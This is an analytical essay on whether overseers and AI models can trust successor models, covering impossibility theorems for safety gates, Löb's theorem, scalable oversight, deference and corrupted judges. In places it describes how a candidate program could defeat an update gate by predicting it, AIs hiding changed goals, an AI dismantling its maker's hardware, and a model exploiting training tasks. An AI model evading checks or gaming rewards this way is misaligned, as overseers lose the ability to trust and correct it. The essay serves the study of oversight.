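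A supervisory tower has an AI at the bottom, a supervisor above it that checks its safety, another supervisor that checks the first, and so on. Gumbau Mezquita assumes that every supervisor is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation a computer can, and that it modifies itself under an update rule like the one above. According to the theorem, no finite tower can then give an algorithmic guarantee that the AI at the bottom will stay safe. Nothing certifies the top supervisor, and adding another level would only move the gap upwards. This closely resembles the argument about overseers, except that all the supervisors are AIs.

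Gumbau Mezquita argues that a supervisor simple enough to trust could miss violations. If it inspects only a fixed part of a system's behaviour, an update could introduce a violation elsewhere without changing anything the supervisor inspects. The alternative is a strong supervisor, which nobody can certify. The paper applies this dilemma to scalable oversight, a family of methods for supervising AIs that are more capable than their overseers.

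The tower theorem is weaker than this suggests. A supervisor might need to be Turing-complete to understand a general AI, but it doesn't have to modify itself. A company can freeze model 4 while it checks model 5, and the theorem doesn't cover frozen supervisors.

The theorem about updates also covers programs whose present safety is unknown. Gumbau Mezquita infers that even when a program is known to be safe, no algorithm can tell whether its next version will be. One of the paper's own examples shows that this does not follow. In it, a program is safe if it always gives an answer, and the update removes every answer except one. Anyone who knows how the update works can predict that every successor will be unsafe. The theorem still holds here, but only because it is impossible to tell in general which programs were safe to begin with.

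Most importantly, even if no checker can handle every program, someone may still be able to judge a particular one. Suppose a program is safe if it always answers with a number that is zero or more. Each update adds one to all of a program's answers, but makes the program freeze wherever its old answer was 13. A program that always answers 13 is safe but its successor freezes, which is unsafe, so this update rule meets the theorem's conditions. A program that always answers 20 has successors that answer 21, 22, 23 and so on, and it is easy to prove that they are all safe. This program's behaviour changes with every update, yet the paper concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

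The same confusion can arise about the tower. Whether a particular supervisor will keep working correctly is a question with a yes-or-no answer, and a trivial program prints the right one. The difficulty is finding out which answer is right, and evidence can help. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check a fixed, finite system, though it may take impossibly long, and that whether a real system ever fails is an empirical question.

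Another of the paper's theorems, closer to everyday testing, concerns a checker that follows a known schedule of finite tests and approves whatever passes them. For any such checker, there is a series of programs that passes at every stage and is unsafe at every stage, because each program misbehaves only on inputs outside that stage's tests. This result depends on the schedule being predictable. If the tests are instead chosen at random, 300 of them have about a 95% chance of catching a program that misbehaves on 1% of inputs, but only about a 0.03% chance of catching one that misbehaves on one input in a million. Random tests are therefore useful against common faults, but the team still has to rely on other evidence about rare ones.

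### Automated gates and the people outside them

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) study an automated gate, a program that always finishes and either accepts or rejects a proposed update. Ideally, the gate would accept every improvement and reject every other update. They prove that no gate can do both for all possible updates, and they have written their three main theorems in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

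Suppose the current program fails at some task. The proposed replacement contains a copy of the gate and uses it to compute the gate's decision about the replacement. If the gate accepts, the replacement fails the task, and if the gate rejects, the replacement succeeds, so the gate is wrong either way. A standard theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way.

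Several obvious repairs fail. Letting the gate pick one improvement from a list, without judging every proposal, fails because the list might contain copies of the current program and one program that succeeds only if the gate doesn't pick it. A gate that makes random choices and is right at least two-thirds of the time also fails, because an ordinary program could try every sequence of coin flips and calculate which answer is more likely. Keeping the gate secret makes the troublesome replacement harder to construct, but that replacement still exists.

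Time limits do help. If a gate gives each of a fixed number of candidates a fixed amount of time on the task, it can run them all. A candidate that ran the gate inside itself would run out of time. The gate's verdict is then always correct about performance within the limit, but true performance can still get worse. Suppose a program solves all ten tasks in a benchmark, but too slowly to score on any of them. Each update makes it fast enough to score on one task but unable to solve another. After five updates, its score has risen from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks it can solve has fallen from 10 to 5. This loss involves no deception. Moser and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation from time to time with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss.

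They also state that their theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a person, because such a gate isn't a program guaranteed to finish. This leaves room for the human-check proposal, but how much depends on what the person does. If reviewers always accept an automated grader's recommendation, the combined system makes the same decisions as the grader alone, so the theorems apply to it. This is a case of deference, in which people let an AI's judgement settle a question they do not check themselves.

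A different paper makes the person's role explicit. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, model the person as an oracle, a standard device in computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and carry on with the answer. The theory does not explain how the oracle reaches its answers. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three arrangements, which they illustrate with a route planner in a car:

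- **Trivial monitoring.** The planner proposes one route, and the driver can only accept it or stop the process.
- **Endpoint action.** The planner offers several routes and the driver chooses one.
- **Involved interaction.** The planner and the driver work out the route together, with questions and answers along the way.

A question counts as real only if its answer could change the result, so a company cannot move up the list by asking reviewers many questions and ignoring the replies. The paper covers systems in use, not in development, but its categories fit release decisions well. A team that can only approve or block model 5 is doing trivial monitoring. Chiodo and colleagues think the particular risks of such monitoring are fatigue, excessive trust in the machine and a lack of courage to stop it. The IDAIS demand for human "assistance" as well as approval seems to require involved interaction.

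Löb's theorem doesn't limit the oracle's judgement, because that judgement lies outside the formal system. Chiodo and colleagues treat the person as fixed, though they don't assume the person is right. The overseer argument, however, is about what happens when the person and their tools change between decisions. A reviewer who asks model 4 before answering is also an unusual oracle, because part of the machine helps produce the answers.

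The earlier construction can sometimes defeat a gate that consults an oracle, too. If the gate consults Ana, a candidate that cannot predict her decision cannot do the opposite of what it calls for. But if the candidate could also consult Ana, or a perfect imitation of her, it could learn her verdict and defeat the gate as before. Moser and colleagues list several ways a proposer can learn to predict a gate, including questioning it, observing its past decisions and reading its comments. Human reviewers also leave decisions and comments behind. Human judgement therefore provides the most protection when the candidate has had little chance to learn to predict it.

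### AIs that would fear their own successors

If anyone who approves a more capable successor has a trust problem, then an AI with goals of its own should have one too. The law professor Peter Salib makes this case in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), using "fear" as shorthand for how such an AI would act. Salib argues that the standard reasons for people to worry about advanced AI apply just as well when the maker is an AI: a capable system can have almost any goal, power is useful for most goals, and it is hard to give a system the goals one intends.

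In Salib's example, an AI whose goal is to make paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The new AI soon starts to dismantle the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the new AI the same goal as its maker might not help. If each AI gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the first has created a stronger competitor. The first AI would need to tie both to the same running score, so that neither could succeed without the other, and Salib argues that even this would not remove all the difficulties.

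Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and aligning an improved version with its own goals. Salib thinks that AIs will probably recognise the danger before they can remove it, since people already recognise it and have not solved alignment. He therefore predicts that, if it were up to the AIs, progress would level off for a while around human-level ability.

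Model 4 would have its own reasons to check model 5 carefully, but this may not help the release team, because it would be checking whether model 5 shared model 4's goals. If those goals differed from what people want, model 4's approval could be a bad sign. An AI that learned to align successors with itself would also stop holding back from building them, without people becoming any safer. Some improvements, such as faster chips, may carry so little risk to an AI's goals that it would have no reason to avoid them.

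Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* describes a more hopeful chain, in which people defer to a first set of AIs and those AIs work on making later deference safer. The chain could then improve with each generation. But people would still have to judge the first AIs without that help, and the improvement could begin only if those AIs had good enough goals and were competent enough.

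## The reply that people trust themselves on evidence

Löb's theorem is a problem for reasoners that demand proof. Paul Christiano replies that a good reasoner can judge a successor on the evidence, as people judge a new surgeon or a new bridge. In his Arbital essay on AIs, he argues that stable self-improvement, in which an agent changes itself and very probably keeps its original goal, is not an especially important problem for AI safety. But by the same reasoning, a release team would not have to prove anything about its own later judgement.

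### A successor as one more thing to estimate

Christiano starts with an agent that shares people's values and estimates any quantity, empirical or mathematical, as well as they do. If model 4 is such an agent, the argument runs as follows:

1. Model 4 considers a possible future that includes model 5.
2. How good that future would be is a quantity like any other, so model 4 can estimate it.
3. Because model 4 estimates as well as people do, its estimate will not be predictably too high or too low.
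4. Model 4 will therefore give model 5's existence the right weight when it decides what to do.

Suppose model 4 assigns a value of 10 points to a sound model 5 and minus 50 to a faulty one. With a 10% chance of a fault, switching on model 5 is worth 4 points on average (90% of 10, minus 10% of 50). With a 20% chance, it is worth minus 2. Model 4 would switch on its successor in the first case but not in the second. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's proof-seeking agent would refuse in both cases, because it could not rule out a fault.

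Step 3 assumes that a good estimator corrects any error it can foresee, though errors that nobody can foresee would remain. If model 4 had evidence that its forecasts for new models usually turned out 10% too high, it would lower the next one. If it scored fifty designs and picked the one with the highest score, luck would probably have inflated that score, but a good estimator would allow for that.

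The step also depends on comparing the reasoner with people. Model 4 will not make mistakes that people would have foreseen, but it may well share their blind spots. When the reasoner is the release team itself, the comparison is trivial because it compares the team with itself. So the argument shows that the team can assess model 5 without a proof about its own later judgement, but it doesn't show how accurate that assessment will be.

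Christiano concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to building an AI that reasons as well as people. If they don't, he thinks they can safely hand it to that AI, which will be as good as they are at engineering reliable systems.

Handing alignment over to an AI works only if the AI is roughly as good at aligning successors as at building them. Issawiki's *Competence gap* calls any shortfall in alignment ability a "competence gap", and traces the term's first use online to Daniel Dewey, who credited the philosopher Nick Bostrom. For example, an AI that specialises in mathematics and programming might take over most design work before it could reason as well as people about anything else. In Issawiki's illustration, well-aligned AIs with an IQ of 80 might be unable to help align AIs with an IQ of 81, and people might not be able to do so in a reasonable time either.

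Christiano accepted that abilities would develop unevenly. But he thought an AI that understood why its designs worked would probably also understand why it had the right goals, especially with people there to explain. This assumes that people understand why the first AI has the right goals. Delegating alignment research to AIs has since become a research topic. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, considers it an especially important use of AI labour and tries to distinguish the ways it could fail.

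### Self-trust as trust in a wise colleague

Christiano says that people trust themselves, to the extent that they do, because they have observed how trustworthy they are. He thinks a reasoner should treat its own judgements much as it treats those of wise peers. If a respected colleague tells Ana that model 5 is safe, she becomes more confident that it is, but she will change her mind if the model deletes a customer's database. She can treat her own verdict from last month the same way. An agent with formal self-trust could not, because it would have to accept whatever it had proved, regardless of what it learned later.

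This attitude also makes self-referential sentences, which the proof of Löb's theorem relies on, somewhat less troublesome. In a version of Christiano's example with a date added, let X be the sentence "On Monday, Ana gives X a probability below 50%." On Tuesday, Ana sees from her notes that she gave X 49%. She now knows that X is true, although on Monday she thought it slightly more likely to be false. Her Monday judgement was evidence about X, and the notes override it. It is harder for the theory of probabilistic self-trust to say what she should have believed on Monday if she had known her own probabilities exactly.

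Christiano also discusses the worry that an AI's first standards of reasoning might become permanent. For example, if model 4 rejects some valid pattern of argument, it may build a model 5 that rejects it too. He replies that an effective reasoner will provisionally accept any pattern that leads to correct predictions. He thinks people developed logic and mathematics in this way, by debating the rules and adjusting them to fit the facts.

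That seems right for patterns that help make predictions a reasoner can check. It is less reassuring for judgements whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as whether a distant successor will still have good goals.

### Tens of changes or billions

A reasoner that weighs evidence well could still fail if it had to be right a huge number of times. In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), Fallenstein imagined an AI that must keep the same goals through billions of rewrites. A risk of failure below one in 100 billion per rewrite would give it at least a 99% chance of success over a billion rewrites. Fallenstein thought only formally verified proofs could give anyone that much confidence.

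Christiano considers "billions" misleading. He expects that once AIs do most of the work of designing AI, a few large improvements will make them so much better at it that the earlier work becomes obsolete. Ten improvements of 30% multiply efficiency by about 13.8, and a millionfold gain would take 53. For a 99% chance of making ten changes without a failure, the risk from each could be at most about one in 1,000, or about one in 2,000 for twenty changes.

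An AI could instead make many small edits. Christiano answers that it can save them up and check them together. At worst, it would still be running at its old speed when a version 30% faster was nearly ready, making it about 23% slower than that version. He also doubts that a package of many edits is as risky as it sounds, because related changes tend to fail together. If each of 1,000 edits had an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the package would fail about 63% of the time, but it would fail only 0.1% of the time if one misunderstanding lay behind all the possible failures, so that they happened together or not at all.

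He gives several reasons to think that ordinary methods could keep the risk of each change low:

- The most worrying bug is a very specific one. It would have to leave the AI working almost as intended while changing its aims, and it would have to make the AI hide the change.
- Earlier versions can watch their successors at work. Deciding when to deceive someone takes some calculation, which they could monitor.
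- An unexpected situation is unlikely to cause bugs in several supervisory systems at once.
- Software bugs do the most harm when an adversary is searching for them, and AI design generally has no adversary.

The point about adversaries looks weaker now, because training can act somewhat like an adversary. It rewards any trick that raises the score, and Mythos 5.1 found tricks in its training tasks that older models had missed.

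The point about supervisory systems is in some tension with what Christiano says about packages of edits, where he expects failures to be correlated, though both claims can be true. Supervisors that are earlier versions of the same AI may have learned from the same data and picked up the same blind spots. Three independent supervisors that each miss a fault 10% of the time will all miss it only 0.1% of the time. If the supervisors share the fault with the model they check (a common-cause error), that figure could be close to 10% or even higher.

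A risk of one in 1,000 is also hard to confirm. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below that level, a tester needs about 3,000 independent trials without a failure. That many trials is realistic for grading transcripts, but here each trial would be a whole change of AI design, and someone would have to follow the successor long enough to see whether it kept its goals. Most of the confidence would have to come from testing smaller parts and understanding the design.

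Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, suggested a different way to relax the requirement, based on a statistical process called a martingale. Suppose developers could define a danger score that is never negative, starts at 1 and reaches 100 before any disaster. If no change raises the score on average, the chance of it ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, however many changes there are. When Muehlhauser raised this idea in the interview, Fallenstein agreed that it would allow slightly larger risks in some circumstances. But the developers would still have to be extremely confident about most changes, and they could not simulate how an AI would behave once it had far more resources than they did.

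### Whether an emulated person could do it

Muehlhauser also asked about an imaginary John Doe, who does not reason by formal logic but feels that, with enough computing power and time to think, he could modify himself many times and keep his goals. Fallenstein thought Doe was probably wrong. People change, but the design of their brains does not, and a self-improving AI would probably change its design far more than evolution has changed human brains in the last five million years.

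Muehlhauser described dealing with evidence very differently after moving from fundamentalist Christianity to scientific naturalism, though as far as anyone knows, the brain's core learning algorithms had stayed the same. Fallenstein added that people may become or stop being environmentalists, but they don't become "triangularists" who feel a moral duty to make everyday tools triangular.

People's record of trusting themselves therefore comes from a fairly stable kind of creature. A release team falls somewhere between John Doe and an ordinary person. When it replaces model 4 with model 5 as its grader, it changes a large part of the system that reads the transcripts, though the members' brains stay the same.

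In the comments on Muehlhauser's *The inefficiency of theoretical discovery* (2013), Steinhardt objected that people seem perfectly able to predict their own behaviour despite Löb's theorem, and he saw no argument that AIs should be different. Christiano partly defended the research. He said that nobody yet had a formal framework for the thought that one's decisions are good because one's beliefs match reality, and that people's ability to think this way does not explain how they do it.

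Fallenstein proposed a test to locate the disagreement. Suppose someone makes a working computer copy of Steinhardt's brain, and the copy tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. Fallenstein expected the copy to end up with very different values or stop working altogether, unless it realised that ordinary reasoning could not make it confident enough and stopped well short of a billion changes. Fallenstein would have thought the Löbian obstacle less important if given a convincing case that the copy would succeed.

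Steinhardt did not try to make that case. Steinhardt's main objection was that the argument for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract and lacked concrete examples. Fallenstein then suggested another interpretation, that perhaps human reasoning could not safely modify itself so many times, but its existence made it likely that some similar, non-logical kind of reasoning could. Steinhardt said this was essentially right, with some hedges.

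Steinhardt and Fallenstein disagreed about where very high confidence could come from, but they were closer than they first appeared. Steinhardt did not claim that a person could safely make a billion changes to their own mind, nor did Fallenstein claim that ordinary human reasoning runs into Löb's theorem. If Christiano's arithmetic is right, the copy would need only ten or twenty large changes, with its earlier versions watching, and would need much less confidence in each one.

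### What Fallenstein conceded and still doubted

By November 2014, Christiano's essay had changed Fallenstein's mind about a lot. In the second stage of the plan in *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, after the first ten or twenty improvements, the AI would invent a way of making decisions that is reliable enough for a much longer series of improvements.

Fallenstein accepted that the first stage could well work with the right first AI. Earlier versions would not have to prevent every bug in later versions, as long as they caught the harmful bugs in time. But Fallenstein did not trust the same scheme to carry an AI through the whole longer series.

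The remaining dispute was mostly about whether people could know that they had built such an AI. They would need to know that it was pursuing the goals they gave it and that it would reason correctly about surprising new problems. Yudkowsky worried mainly about the goals. Fallenstein was more hopeful about them, because a cleanly designed AI might store its goals in a labelled part of its memory, where people could look them up. Today's large models are trained neural networks with no such labelled part, so this reason for hope does not apply to them.

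Fallenstein was more worried about the reasoning. An AI writing a database program can use rough judgement to choose its algorithms, then prove that the finished program meets its specification. Fallenstein knew of no similarly strong method for philosophical questions, such as whether to accept a new axiom of set theory. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog likewise points out that people generally cannot verify answers to philosophical questions, so it is less clear how an AI could come to know them.

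People would therefore have to rely on tests, which could not directly cover the first AI's checks on much later agents. Fallenstein expected to follow the outline of such a check but not most of its details. Fallenstein also named two problems that Yudkowsky's theorem-proving test would miss:

- **Ontological crises.** An AI may discover that the concepts in its goals don't fit the world as it now understands it. If its goal is to protect people, for example, it may have to decide whether a computer copy of a person counts.
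- **The Cartesian boundary.** An AI may start out treating its own mind as separate from the world, and later have to reason about itself as a physical object that other things can damage or change.

Fallenstein wanted to test an AI on small versions of both problems. Researchers could also plant bad patterns of reasoning in its memory to see whether it rejected them, and check that it could undo conclusions it had drawn from a method that later proved faulty. They would need to understand the design well enough to expect the same good reasoning outside the tests. Even then, Fallenstein had a "lingering fear" that the real world might be too different.

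Christiano agreed in the comments that the goals were the main difficulty, but was less convinced that research on stable self-modification would help with them. He thought that both of Fallenstein's problems were problems of making good predictions about the world, and in particular about the AIs one runs. He did not think it especially likely that a system would predict well in some contexts and badly in others, and he expected the usual techniques to prevent this. He also did not see a special role for formal proofs.

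His answer works better for the Cartesian boundary than for ontological crises. An AI that misunderstands its own hardware will make wrong predictions about it and can learn from them. But an AI can't learn from observation whether a computer copy counts as a person under its goal. People face the same kind of question when they approve a successor, because even if they can predict its behaviour accurately, they still have to decide whether that behaviour would be good.

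Fallenstein also reported that Yudkowsky expected AIs to help improve AI well before they reached human level, much as compilers already save programmers from writing machine code. Christiano agreed that AIs might do the great majority of the tasks in AI research by then, though he would not normally call this self-improvement. But Christiano's main argument assumes an AI that estimates as well as people do. If he is right about the timing, overseers will spend years depending on AI tools that cannot yet do this.

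### Reading the record with the judgement in question

Christiano admits that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy. The question is especially hard when the source is the agent's own judgement. Suppose the release team reviews its last twenty decisions and concludes that all were right. To do this, it has to judge how twenty models turned out, using many of the same people and tools it used for the original decisions. If they tend to miss one kind of fault, they will miss it in the review too.

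William Alston's "Epistemic Circularity" (1986) examines this problem, using sense perception as its main example. Someone who argues that perception is reliable because of its track record has to know that past perceptions were accurate, and finds that out by looking, listening and measuring. Anyone who accepts the argument's premises is therefore already relying on perception in practice. The argument is still not circular in the ordinary logical sense, because its premises cover only individual occasions, such as one when someone seemed to see a tree and there was a tree, and do not include the claim that perception is reliable.

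Jonathan Vogel, in *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000), showed how easy such support can be to get. Roxanne drives a car with a fuel gauge that works well, though she has never checked it. She sees that it reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full. She then concludes that the gauge was right on this occasion, since it read "full" when the tank was full. After many readings like this, she concludes that the gauge is reliable.

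Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel used the example against reliabilism, the theory that beliefs count as knowledge if they are true and a reliable process produces them. Each of Roxanne's steps seems to meet this standard, but she clearly has not tested her gauge. In *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002), Stewart Cohen raised the same objection to any theory that lets people gain knowledge from a source before they know it is reliable. Such a theory would apparently let people confirm that their colour vision is reliable by looking at coloured slides and noting that each slide that looks red is red.

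Suppose the team is 80% confident that its grader, model 4, is sound. The grader marks 100 transcripts, and when the team has it check those marks, it approves all of them. If a faulty grader would also have approved all its own marks, the team should still be 80% confident.

Now suppose that a colleague secretly adds five faulty transcripts. A sound grader has a 95% chance of catching each one, and a faulty grader has a 50% chance. If model 4 catches all five, the team's confidence should rise to about 99%. This test is informative because model 4 could have failed it. In *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), Michael Titelbaum describes bootstrapping as a "no-lose investigation", one that can support a hypothesis but never count against it.

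The colleague's test is still partly circular, since the colleague had to judge which transcripts were faulty. Any check eventually relies on some judgement that nobody has checked independently. But Alston did not think this made track records worthless. If perception is in fact reliable, and people may trust it without first proving that it is, then the premises of their track-record argument are justified and can justify its conclusion. The argument still cannot persuade someone who doubts perception, because that person has no reason to accept the premises.

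In later work, Alston stressed a drawback of this answer. A believer in crystal balls could use the ball's own reports to build an equally impressive record for it. Similarly, inconsistent theories prove their own soundness. So even if the support a source gives itself can justify belief in a good source, it does little to separate good sources from bad ones.

Michael Bergmann's *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* (2004) argues that circular support can be harmless for someone who had no doubts about the source, but not for someone who starts out doubting it. A release team rarely has reason to doubt its members' eyesight or their ability to recognise a deleted database. It does have reason to doubt its AI tools, since its job includes looking for hidden faults in AI models, and graders such as Mythos 5.1 have already shown a slight bias. Model 4's own assessment cannot settle a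 doubt about model 4, so the team needs evidence that does not depend on that model, such as faults that people planted themselves or failures that customers noticed.

So people can reasonably trust their basic judgement without proving it sound, but that trust does not automatically extend to every tool they use to judge. A track record also becomes less relevant when the tools change. Suppose people read all the transcripts themselves for the first eighteen of the team's twenty decisions, and relied on model 4's grading for the last two. Even if all twenty turned out well, only two tested the current reliance on model 4.

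Laplace's rule of succession is a rough formula for someone who starts with no other information. After n successes and no failures, it puts the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). That is about 95% after twenty successful decisions but only 75% after two. Before relying on the shorter record, the team could build it up by running model 4 on old cases whose outcomes people had established without its help.

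## What self-trust requires when beliefs are probabilities

Löb's theorem is about proof. A release team that gives its next decision a 75% or 95% chance of being right is not trying to prove anything about itself, and in 2013 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong showed that the theorem's obvious counterpart for probabilities is false.

The counterpart replaces "T proves P" with "the reasoner gives P a probability of at least 90%". The claim is then that a reasoner who can prove "if I give P at least 90%, then P" can already prove P. Suppose P is the sentence 0 = 1, and the reasoner knows that its probabilities for a claim and its opposite add up to 100%. It can then prove that it gives 0 = 1 less than 90%. This means it can prove that the condition in "if I give 0 = 1 at least 90%, then 0 = 1" is false, so it can prove the whole statement. If the counterpart held, the reasoner could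 also prove 0 = 1, which no consistent reasoner can do.

The usual derivation of Löb's theorem relies on the fact that when a theory proves a sentence, it can also prove that it has done so. A reasoner whose beliefs are probabilities knows those probabilities only to within a small margin. If it gives a sentence 90%, it may be certain only that it gives the sentence more than 89.99%. The derivation needs the same threshold throughout, so even a tiny margin stops it.

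Armstrong's observation removes an obstacle, but it gives no reason to trust a successor. In the example, the reasoner can vouch for its belief in 0 = 1 only because it knows that it has no such belief. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong did not prove that any agent would leave its successor alone. Yudkowsky had given a similar warning in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), about related work on reasoners that assign probabilities to statements about their own probabilities. He warned that the obstacle would remain until someone had a version that a computer could run and had worked out how a self-modifying agent would use it.

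Researchers later found a way for such agents to have consistent beliefs about themselves, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. *Seeking Collaborators* explains that the device lets a computation foresee the output of any computation, including itself. Nobody knows how to build one. An agent that had one could also foresee everything its successor would do, so the device doesn't help with Vingean reflection.

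### The reflection principle

Philosophers had already asked how a person's probabilities today should relate to the ones they expect to have later. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule called the reflection principle, or Reflection:

P(H | P′(H) = r) = r

H is a claim, such as "model 5 is safe". P stands for Ana's probabilities today and P′ for her probabilities at a later time, say Friday. The vertical bar means "given that". So Ana's probability for H today, given that she will assign it 90% on Friday, should be 90%. In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs describes this as treating one's future selves as experts.

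The rule fits ordinary learning well. Suppose Ana is waiting for a test result that will move her confidence to either 90% or 10%, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Her confidence now should be 50%, the average of the two. If it were 70%, she would expect the test to lower it on average, so she should lower it now.

Van Fraassen also argued that anyone who violates the rule will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 50% chance that she will be at 90% on Friday, but on that supposition she gives H only 60% today. A bookmaker could then proceed as follows:

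1. Today Ana sells a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if model 5 is safe. The bookmaker cancels the sale if she is not at 90% on Friday.
2. She also pays 10 cents today for a side bet that returns 20 cents if she does reach 90%.
3. If she reaches 90%, she buys an identical ticket on Friday for 90 cents.

If Ana reaches 90%, the two tickets cancel out and leave her down 30 cents. The side bet earns her 10 cents, so she loses 20 cents overall. If she doesn't reach 90%, she loses the 10 cents she paid for the side bet. She loses money either way, even though she considered every bet fair when she made it.

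The bookmaker is exploiting Ana's doubt about her judgement on Friday. Whether the doubt is a mistake depends on what she expects to happen before then. According to Rescorla, in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, most philosophers find Reflection implausible because of cases like these:

- **A drug.** Ana knows that someone will give her a drug that makes people certain they can fly. In an hour she will be certain, but that is no reason to believe it now.
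- **Forgetting.** Ana knows that she had spaghetti for dinner tonight. A year from now she will have forgotten, and will give it perhaps 10%, because that is how often she eats spaghetti. She shouldn't lower her confidence today.

An overseer could face both problems. Suppose Ana will spend the week reading summaries that model 5 has picked from its own transcripts, and she knows they will look good whether or not the model is safe. If she still expects them to make her 90% confident that model 5 is safe, that confidence will not be evidence of whether it is. The summaries would not have this effect if she remembered on Friday how the model had chosen them and discounted them properly. So she must expect her judgement to get worse in some way. Experiments have found that this sometimes happens when people rely on AI help.

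Forgetting is a more ordinary problem. Today's team may know that the answers to a test leaked into model 4's training data. If the people who know this leave and nobody writes it down, next year's team may trust the test far too much.

Van Fraassen (1995) noted that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would derange him and had his crew tie him to the mast. Green and Hitchcock, in *Reflections on reflection*, defend Reflection by stressing that van Fraassen treated a statement like "I am 90% sure" as a commitment rather than a report about the speaker's mind. They argue that this reading makes the principle less counterintuitive than it looks. But a release team wondering how good next year's verdict will be needs a prediction, and reading its probabilities as commitments doesn't provide one.

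Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, keeps the original rule for favourable changes such as learning, and adds a backward-looking rule for unfavourable ones such as forgetting. This suggests that a later team of overseers should sometimes defer to an earlier one. For example, a team that has lost the people who knew about the leaked answers would do well to follow their notes.

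### When the later judge may be corrupted

An overseer often doesn't know whether its later judgement will be sound. Suppose today's overseer gives model 5 a 50% chance of being safe, and a later judge, perhaps the same people with new tools, will report that probability as either 0.9 or 0.1. A sound judge gives the two reports equally often and is calibrated, so 90% of the models it scores at 0.9 are safe, as are 10% of those it scores at 0.1. A corrupted judge always reports 0.9. The judge has a 20% chance of being corrupted, and we assume for now that this chance doesn't depend on whether the model is safe.

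In 1,000 such cases, the judge would be sound in 800 and corrupted in 200. When sound, it reports 0.9 in 400 cases, and 360 of those models are safe. When corrupted, it always reports 0.9, but only 100 of the 200 models are safe. Altogether, 460 of the 600 models that score 0.9 are safe, so today's overseer should give a model with that score only about a 0.77 probability of being safe.

Suppose approving a safe model gains 1, approving an unsafe one loses 3, and refusing gains nothing. Approval breaks even when the probability that the model is safe is 0.75, because 0.75 × 1 equals 0.25 × 3. The overseer has to decide today whether to commit to following the later verdict.

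| Chance of corruption | Probability of safety after a 0.9 report | Average result of following the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| 10% | 0.83 | +0.17 |
| 20% | 0.77 | +0.04 |
| 30% | 0.72 | −0.09 |
| 50% | 0.63 | −0.35 |

Each extra percentage point in the probability that the judge is corrupted reduces the benefit by 0.013 on average, so the benefit disappears at about 23%. Above that level, today's overseer should refuse to be bound by the later verdict, even if the judge is still more likely to be sound than corrupted.

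If corruption always favours approval, only a sound judge will report 0.1. Today's overseer can then safely promise to obey a later rejection, however likely corruption is, while treating a later approval only as evidence. Corruption seems more likely to favour approval than rejection if an unsafe model causes it.

But if unsafe models cause the corruption, an approval is even weaker evidence of safety. Suppose corruption never happens when model 5 is safe and happens 40% of the time when it is unsafe, so the overall rate is still 20%. As before, a sound judge gives 0.9 to 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. Of 1,000 models, 450 safe ones and 230 unsafe ones now score 0.9, so after seeing that score the overseer should put the probability that model 5 is safe at only about 0.66. The overseer should then refuse to commit once the overall chance of corruption passes about 11%, less than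 half the earlier limit. The overseer therefore needs to know not only how often judges go wrong, but also whether they go wrong in the same cases as the models.

### Trusting a judge enough to let it decide

The examples of the drug and the corrupted judge suggest that Reflection requires too much trust in later selves. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues argue in *Deference Done Better* (2021) that Reflection is also too strict, because it rules out deferring to anyone who might doubt their own expertise.

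In a simple version of one of their examples, model 5 is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The judge will be 90% confident that it is safe if it is, and 80% confident that it is unsafe if it isn't. Ana knows all this, so if she learned that the judge was 90% confident that the model was safe, she could be certain that it was. Under Reflection, she would have to be only 90% confident. Yet in both cases the judge's confidence is closer to the truth than Ana's 50%, so she should be glad to let the judge decide.

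Under a popular repair, Ana adopts the opinion the judge would have after learning that their own opinion was the expert one. This rule is too weak. Suppose the judge always gives 80% to the wrong answer, so Ana would lose every bet she let them make. She can still satisfy the repaired rule, because the judge could work out the truth if they learned which opinion was the expert one.

Dorst and colleagues propose that to defer to a judge is to prefer, for any decision, to let the judge's probabilities settle it instead of one's own. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition they call Total Trust:

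E(X | E′(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

X is any quantity with an uncertain value, E is Ana's estimate of it, and E′ is the judge's. If Ana learns that the judge's estimate is at least t, her own estimate should then be at least t, but it doesn't have to match the judge's.

The corrupted judge illustrates half of the proof. Let X be a ticket that pays $1 if model 5 is safe. With a 20% chance of corruption, a report of 0.9 makes the ticket worth only 77 cents to today's overseer, so Total Trust fails. Given a choice between the ticket and a fixed 85 cents, a judge who has reported 0.9 will take the ticket, but the overseer would prefer the money. Whenever Total Trust fails, someone can construct a choice like this.

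Even so, the same overseer was willing to let the judge decide about model 5 when a bad approval lost 3. If a bad approval lost 5, following the verdict would lose 0.24 on average (460 gains of 1 and 140 losses of 5, divided by 1,000). Someone who fully trusts a judge would accept its verdict at any stakes, but an overseer who suspects corruption has to reconsider whether to follow it each time the stakes go up.

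Total Trust is also equivalent to expecting the judge's estimates to be more accurate than one's own on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Dorst and colleagues found that expecting a judge to do better on only one standard measure, the Brier score, does not guarantee any interesting kind of deference.

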